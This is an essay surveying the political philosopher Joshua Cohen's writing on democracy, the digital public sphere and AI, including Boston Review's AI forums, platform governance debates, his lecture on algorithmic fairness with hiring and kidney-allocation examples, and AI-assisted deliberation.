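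Acemoglu does not think any of this is inevitable. Most people shared in the gains from new technology in the three decades after the Second World War, and he argues that this could happen again with AI if governments changed their policies, engineers and companies changed their norms, and democratic institutions provided oversight. A year earlier, in *Good Jobs*, Cohen had assumed without argument that companies could choose to build AI that amplifies workers. Acemoglu's essay gives that argument, but it makes the choice look much harder than Cohen's paper did.

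In "A World with Less Work", a response published in Boston Review, the economist Daniel Susskind used Acemoglu's own comparison with climate change to criticize him. Climate policy requires both cutting emissions (mitigation) and adapting to the warming that happens anyway, but Susskind argued that Acemoglu offered only mitigation. Acemoglu had dismissed the idea of building shared prosperity mainly on redistribution as a fantasy. Susskind answered that this would be necessary only if most people had no work, and asked what should happen if 15 or 20 per cent had none. He argued that the state may have to guarantee jobs if work is the only source of meaning, but that otherwise it could give people an income and help them find purpose elsewhere.

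Susskind suspected that Acemoglu had assumed that people need jobs to have a purpose. He pointed out that 53 per cent of American workers report being "not engaged" in their work and another 13 per cent "actively disengaged", while 15 million people in Britain volunteer. His objection also applies to Cohen's defence of work in *Good Jobs*. Cohen could answer that the American figures show how bad many jobs are, which is a reason to improve them. But better jobs don't help people who can't get one, and Susskind is right that AI policy should include a plan for them.

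In his final reply, Acemoglu argued that it was not too late to redirect AI. He made the case again in July 2026 in *The Atlantic* article *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To*, calling for "pro-worker AI". He also still expects little growth from AI, and told Fortune (2026) that it would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.55 per cent over the next decade. AI's abilities are growing so quickly that any such ten-year estimate is very uncertain.

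In their introduction, *From the Editors*, Cohen and Chasman wrote that the promises of AI were "increasingly overshadowed by its perils", including unemployment, disinformation, bias and surveillance. They praised the collection for its vision of how to redirect the technology. They also drew attention to an essay outside the forum by the philosopher Annette Zimmermann, who argued that some kinds of AI are too risky to design. Her claim is stronger than Acemoglu's, and the editors presented it without adopting it.

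The editors wrote that "the singularity is not here", referring to the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and begin to transform the world beyond recognition. The publicity for Haymarket Books' *Redesigning AI* (2021) predicted that AI "will not create superintelligence anytime soon". Many people believed this in 2021, but Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. It adds that in July Anthropic published two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. The editors' sentence has held up better because it described only the present.

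### "The AI We Deserve" (2024)

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, led the second forum. In his essay for Boston Review (2024), he rejects two common attitudes to AI. "Realists" accept the technology as it is and want to regulate it or widen access to it. "Refuseniks" think its military and corporate origins have permanently spoiled it. Morozov objects that both treat today's AI as the only possible kind, and asks what computer scientists might have built without the Cold War.

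His answer starts with the General Problem Solver, a 1957 program that worked best when someone had fixed the goal and the rules in advance. Morozov thinks this kind of problem-solving resembled the work of clerks in the armies, companies and government offices that backed the research. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later admitted that the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade scientists in other subjects to fund it. Morozov regards that as a failure of democracy. He suggests that with public oversight, researchers might have explored how computers could help citizens imagine different futures or learn by "messing about".

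The history doesn't show that the other path would have produced anything as useful. Morozov himself built a language-learning app in less than an afternoon, with ChatGPT writing the code, and calls it the most powerful tool he has used in over two decades of study. People can evidently use commercial AI for purposes that no manager set. His worry about power still holds, because a few companies control the systems his app relies on.

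In *Trust Issues*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2024) concentrated on that problem and blamed the closed corporate ecosystem. They argued that AI's history need not determine its future and that democratic governments should develop AI tools of their own. This is more practical than asking what might have happened in the 1950s, and a government could begin at once. But Morozov's history is a warning to them, because public money paid for much of early AI and the public had almost no say in it. Government AI would deserve more trust than corporate AI only if citizens could influence its purpose. Morozov draws a similar conclusion, "'Democratic AI' requires actual democracy," which another respondent in Boston Review quotes with approval.

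Morozov's essay also discussed Terry Winograd, who had led Stanford's Program on Liberation Technology with Cohen. Morozov praised him for turning away from imitating human intelligence in the 1980s, but criticised the Coordinator, a program Winograd designed with Fernando Flores that had office workers label their messages as requests, promises or orders. Morozov thought it still treated working together as a way to reach fixed goals. In his response to the essay, Winograd wrote that the hardest question was what the political path forward should look like.

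The introduction to the issue is credited to Boston Review (2024), not to Cohen or Chasman by name. The magazine saw "democratic optimism" throughout the issue and concluded that all the respondents agreed "we can build the AI we want". That conclusion was generous, because the respondent who quoted Morozov on democracy was tired of reading about AI and hoped only that it might become "moderately useful" once people stopped expecting it to save them.

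Cohen was working for Apple when both forums appeared, but neither reads like an attempt to protect his employer's industry. Haymarket Books (2025), which sells the book edition, *AI Futures*, describes Morozov's aim as taking control of AI away from Silicon Valley. The harshest criticism, though, came from contributors. The 2021 note Cohen signed mentions only one technology company, Facebook, and only for its old motto about moving fast and breaking things. That may mean little, since an editor's note introduces other people's work, but readers can't take the magazine's attacks on the industry as Cohen's own.

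None of the issues from winter 2025 to spring 2026 took AI as its theme, but the magazine held two events on the subject. The first was a public discussion of "The AI We Deserve" at Stanford in February 2025. The second, *Artificial Reason*, was held online in May 2026 and covered how AI is changing the decisions of governments and individuals, including decisions in war. In June 2026 the magazine published *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay by the mathematician Michael Harris on what machines that prove theorems might do to human understanding. It begins with a prize-winning mathematician who told the Queen of Belgium that people choose his profession "because we like it". Cohen had included the same kind of pleasure in his definition of a good job, and mathematicians now have to ask how much of it will remain when a machine can find the proof first.

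## How he came to write about the internet and AI

In 2004 Cohen and Fung relied on the informal public sphere to involve the many citizens who would never sit on a school council. On 28 February 2009, at a symposium of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Cohen asked how the internet was affecting that sphere. He spoke partly as a magazine editor and admitted at the start that nobody could say much with confidence. Facebook and Twitter were too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

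### Four tests for the internet

Cohen compared the internet with an ideal discussion of public affairs, in which people exchange reasons with those who disagree, get information easily, have equal chances to influence others and rely on high-quality information.

He thought it was too early to judge how well people reasoned together online. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the links on conservative blogs led to liberal ones, and liberal blogs linked to conservative ones no more often. But offline, too, people mostly talk to those who agree with them, except at work, and bloggers were an unusually partisan group. He saw no evidence that the separation was growing.

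Access to information had clearly improved because it now cost everyone less, though access was still unequal and citizens did not seem to be better informed on average. People's chances of having influence had improved less. Anyone could publish, but a few sites drew most of the traffic and nearly all the others were hard to notice.

Cohen was alarmed only about quality. Newspapers were losing the classified advertising that had helped to pay for their reporting, and 15,000 journalists had lost their jobs in the previous year. He argued that bloggers could not take over investigative journalism because they lacked the money, training, access and legal protection, and that blogs lived "parasitically" off the work of reporters. He mentioned three remedies without choosing between them: donors could endow newspapers or non-profit newsrooms such as ProPublica, public broadcasting could expand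 into print, or a national endowment could pay for journalism according to the size of its audience. Paying by audience size looks the weakest on his own terms, because an investigation into a small town's water supply may matter a great deal to very few readers.

### Conditions and norms

Twelve years later he had a fuller standard. Cohen and Fung (2021), in *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, describe the public sphere as the place where citizens detect problems, bring them to public view, suggest ways to deal with them and argue about whether they are worth the trouble. Search engines, news aggregators and social media now carry much of this activity, which makes it a digital public sphere. For it to serve democracy, every citizen needs five things:

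- Rights: basic liberties, including freedom of expression and association, so that nobody can silence people for their opinions.
- Expression: a good and equal chance to say things in public.
- Access: reliable and instructive information.
- Diversity: the chance to hear a wide range of views on public questions.
- Communicative power: the chance to find people with similar concerns and act with them, for example by organising a protest.

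Cohen and Fung call the whole set of conditions substantive communicative freedom, which requires much more than freedom from censorship. A country that never censored anyone but had only one newspaper and no internet could satisfy the condition of rights and fail most of the others.

Laws and software can provide only part of this, so citizens also have to follow three norms. Fung explained them at the book's launch, which the research institute Data & Society published as *Digital Technology and Democratic Theory*. People should care about truth and avoid spreading falsehoods. They should aim at the common good, including the good of those who disagree with them. They should also be civil. Civility here means listening to other people long enough to understand them and explaining yourself in return, not politeness.

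Online harassment shows why the conditions depend on the norms. Suppose a bus driver writes a post about faulty brakes, and 300 strangers each send her an insulting message. Nobody has censored her, but if she gives up posting, she loses her equal chance of expression, passengers lose a source of reliable information, and other drivers who noticed the same fault may never find one another. The law can punish a threat, but a single rude message is usually legal, and most of the harm comes from the number of messages. If the platform deletes all 300, it restricts many people's speech to protect one person's, so it would be much better if most of the 300 had never wanted to send the message.

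Cohen and Fung apply this standard to the mass media of the mid-twentieth century and to social media. In Fung's summary, mass media did better on truth and civility, largely because trained journalists made it their job to expose falsehoods. Social media do better on expression and diversity. Newspapers rejected all the angry opinion pieces Fung wrote as a graduate student, and the journalists they did publish had mostly gone to the same schools and relied heavily on government sources. The result on access is mixed, because the internet offers more reliable information but also far more noise.

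This is a rough judgement rather than a measurement. One of the gains in diversity Fung counted was the range of opinions about whether the climate is changing. But scientists have answered that question, so posts that add to the diversity of views on it can also make reliable information harder to find. A platform has to decide how to balance diversity of views against access to reliable information.

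Cohen had also become more worried about division. In 2009 he had seen "not much to fear" in people's habit of talking to the like-minded. The political theorist Rahel Süß (2022), who reviewed the volume containing the chapter, lists uniform information and affective polarisation (hostility towards people on the other political side) among the threats that he and Fung identify.

### What governments, platforms and citizens should do

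Cohen and Fung divide the work of repair among governments, platforms and citizens. According to Süß, they call for attention to the regulation of speech and powerful companies, the production of high-quality information, privacy and security, and a civic culture in which people behave responsibly. They also want companies to design their platforms so that users act as citizens.

To do this, Fung suggested that each large platform set up a dozen teams, each with an ethicist, a data scientist and a software engineer, and give each team one democratic value to improve. A team would show different versions of a feed to different users and compare the results. He guessed that this could raise a feed's orientation towards truth by 20 to 40 per cent in about five weeks, though somebody would first have to decide how to measure truth. But he was right to concentrate on the feed. By his figure, YouTube's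 algorithm supplies 70 per cent of what people watch there, so changing its recommendations could affect far more of what they watch than deleting the worst videos would.

Cohen and Fung (2023), in *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere*, put more emphasis on users. According to the Habermas Forum's *Symposium on "Ein neuer Strukturwandel der Öffentlichkeit"*, the article was one of several responses to a new book by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work on the public sphere Cohen had used since at least 2009. Cohen and Fung argue that digital technology still has considerable democratic potential, citing mass protests and cities' open-data projects. They think people will realise this potential only by taking more responsibility for how discussion proceeds. For instance, they argue that the norm of truth requires citizens to tell information from propaganda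 as authors as well as readers. Including authors is sensible, because a social media user who believes a false story can send it to thousands of people, whereas a newspaper reader might have repeated it to a few friends.

There may still be too few responsible users. Patberg (2025) reports in *What is Social Media’s Place in Democracy?* that the political theorist Simone Chambers, another contributor to the symposium, argues that the public sphere is fragmenting because certain political actors deliberately polarise it. Explaining civility to these actors won't stop them. Cohen and Fung can reply that a polarising message spreads only if people pass it on, so a more careful public would weaken it. They also ask for regulation and better design, so their case doesn't rest on civility alone.

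### Lazar on governing platforms

Cohen was a discussant at the seminar on the philosopher Seth Lazar's lectures at Stanford on 26 January 2023 (McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, *Tanner Lecture*, 2023). Lazar doubts that existing theories can guide platforms. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that theories of free expression are mainly about when a government may interfere with speech. A platform can't avoid interfering, because it has to decide how long posts may be, who can reply and which posts appear at the top, and any choice encourages some kinds of communication over others.

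Cohen and Fung largely escape this objection, because four of their five conditions concern what people can actually do. Lazar places them in the tradition from which he takes his idea that a lively public keeps power in check. But they are more vulnerable to his point about attention. If 10,000 people on a local network each write one post a day and read 50, the average post gets 50 readers whatever the platform does, so the platform can give one post more readers only by taking them from others. Equal chances of expression favour giving every post 50 readers. Access to reliable information favours giving more to the reporter who checked her facts, and diversity favours giving more to people with unusual opinions. Cohen and Fung give good reasons to care about all of these, but the conditions alone don't settle how much each should count.

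Lazar wants a theory of "communicative justice" to provide a common standard for such choices. His theory combines individual freedom, equality between people and collective self-government, which can also conflict, so applying it still requires judgement. Patberg makes a related criticism of the many plans for reforming social media, which he says propose designs before settling what purpose they should serve. Platforms can help people learn, debate, protest or vote, and a design that suits one purpose may not suit another. He would give priority to helping people far from power get their problems onto the political agenda. This criticism applies less to Cohen and Fung, who begin by saying what the public sphere is for and give high priority to bringing neglected problems to public view.

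Süß thinks that the volume neglects the power that comes from owning, designing and controlling technology, and she quotes Cohen and Fung's advice to companies as an example. Advice is a weak remedy if companies earn more from feeds that make people angry. Apple, Google and Amazon used this kind of power in January 2021, when they cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Fung said at the launch that this must have felt to Parler's users like a state breaking up a dissident's printing press, and he put the companies' property rights about twelfth on his list of considerations. It would be valuable to know what Cohen thought, since he worked for one of the three companies.

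### "The Reach of Fairness"

Cohen's work on AI grew out of the same concerns. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in a Democratic Culture* lists him on an Oxford panel with the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. The panel came before the Stanford seminar, since Louise Richardson introduced it as vice-chancellor and she left that post at the end of 2022. Cohen returned on 6 June 2024 to give the institute's annual lecture, "The Reach of Fairness".

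He argued there that the debate about fair algorithms was too narrow. People usually ask whether a program treats one group worse than another, for example, whether hiring software rejects women. According to Ward and Rivers in *Write Up*, Cohen thought this question left out unfairness to individuals, the wider social conditions in which organisations make their decisions, and the distribution of income and wealth.

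Cohen took his example of unfairness to individuals from American employment law. An employee who asks for time off on a holy day wants to avoid a "cruel choice" between her job and her convictions. She isn't complaining that her employer holds down a disadvantaged group. Cohen connected this with the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a requirement that people must meet to reach many opportunities. Some laws stop employers from asking applicants about their credit history, criminal convictions or current employment, and Cohen thought their main purpose was to remove such bottlenecks.

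Software could make a bottleneck much tighter. Suppose 20 employers judge applications separately, and each has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting a man who has been out of work for a year. The chance that all of them reject him is about 1 per cent. If all 20 use the same screening program, and it has an 80 per cent chance of rejecting him, the chance that all of them reject him is 80 per cent. The program may treat men and women, or black and white applicants, exactly alike, so an ordinary test would find no bias. Cohen's approach gives a reason to change the program anyway. Employers would still face hard cases, because some narrow requirements are reasonable, such as a bus company asking about convictions for drunk driving.

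Cohen used kidney transplants to show how little a fair organisation can achieve by itself. More people need kidneys than can get them, so hospitals use an algorithm to choose among those on a waiting list. Suppose 500 people in a rich district and 500 in a poor one need a kidney. In the rich district 400 get on the list, but in the poor district only 200 do, because the others lack money or don't know how to apply. There are 150 kidneys, and the algorithm gives everyone on the list the same 25 per cent chance. On average, 100 kidneys go to the rich district and 50 to the poor one. The algorithm is fair to everyone on the list, but a person who needs a kidney in the poor district is half as likely to get one as a person in the rich district.

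The hospital could try to correct this by favouring listed patients from the poor district until each district got 75. This would raise their chances to 37.5 per cent but cut those of listed patients from the rich district to below 19 per cent. That would be hard to justify to the person next on the list, and the 300 people in the poor district who never got on the list would still have no chance. Only better access to health care would help them. Ward and Rivers report that Cohen concluded that organisations guided by such limited views of fairness do "too little, too late" to make opportunity independent of birth. A hospital should still attend to its algorithm, since an unfair one would make things worse.

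In the most ambitious part of the lecture, Cohen applied Rawls's difference principle, with its concern for the least advantaged, to the development of AI. Drawing on recent research, he considered how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might benefit lower-skilled workers. Economists have good evidence that they can. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved most, while the best gained little.

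But workers who become more productive don't necessarily earn more or keep their jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces work more than it assists people. Other causes may explain part of the fall, but inexperienced workers are the group that the assistant in the earlier study had helped most. That assistant could only advise a human agent, whereas current systems can handle many conversations alone.

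Cohen's principle is useful here because it applies beyond the workplace. A tool that lets junior staff catch up with senior staff may do nothing for people with the worst jobs or none. Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's main institutions, so AI companies could not satisfy it by themselves. Governments would also have to use taxes, public research and labour law to spread the gains.

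In his abstract, in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Reach of Fairness* (2024), Cohen writes that AI at scale also affects fair political liberties. Neither the abstract nor the write-up mentions superintelligence or catastrophic risk. The day after the lecture, the institute held a workshop where participants discussed the lecture and democracy within companies, as described in its *AI-Enabled Democracy and Corporate Democratization*. The institute's *Oxford Philosophy, Law, and Politics Colloquium* lists him as a speaker for 2026–27 and gives his current title as Senior Faculty Director at Apple University.

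### Is deliberation the wrong model?

In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published an essay that challenges the use of deliberative democracy in research on AI. It mainly criticizes Landemore, who wants randomly chosen groups of citizens to debate public questions and thinks AI could help millions take part. The essay argues that this view of politics leaves out power. It says people get involved because they belong to a group or care about a cause, and accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. Parties, unions and movements keep them involved over the long term, whereas a randomly chosen group disbands after a few weekends.

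Much of this criticism does not apply to Cohen. He gave political parties a central place in 1989, wrote a book with Rogers about organised groups and said that a believer in deliberation could support a strike. Communicative power, one of his five conditions for the digital public sphere, is the ability to organise. But people can have the opportunity to organise without forming an organisation. Social media can bring protesters to a square within days, and the essay gives good reasons to ask what still connects them a year later. Cohen's older work with Rogers helps more with that question than the five conditions do.

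The essay also discusses the kidney algorithm. Doctors and scientists at first dominated the debate over its design, and patients and donor families had to push to be included. They argued for ten years before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. The essay treats this as a model of how a public forms around a shared problem. Cohen's lecture suggests a limit to this model. People who never got on the waiting list were probably also the least likely to join the argument about how to run it, so even a decade of bargaining could have left them out.

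Other researchers want AI to help with public discussion itself. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines software that collects many people's opinions and drafts statements they might agree on. Some versions use a language model to predict how each person would rate a statement. Revel and Pénigaud think such tools could help a public understand itself, but they warn against using them to make binding decisions. This position fits the role Cohen gives the informal public sphere.

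The same software raises an awkward question about his 1989 test of legitimacy, under which a decision is legitimate if free and equal people could reach a reasoned agreement on it. A good enough model might predict that agreement before anyone had spoken. Cohen can answer that he wanted institutions to copy the discussion as well as its result, and that people who argue often change their minds in unexpected ways. If models could predict those changes too, he would have to defend public argument as something citizens should do for themselves even when the outcome is already known.
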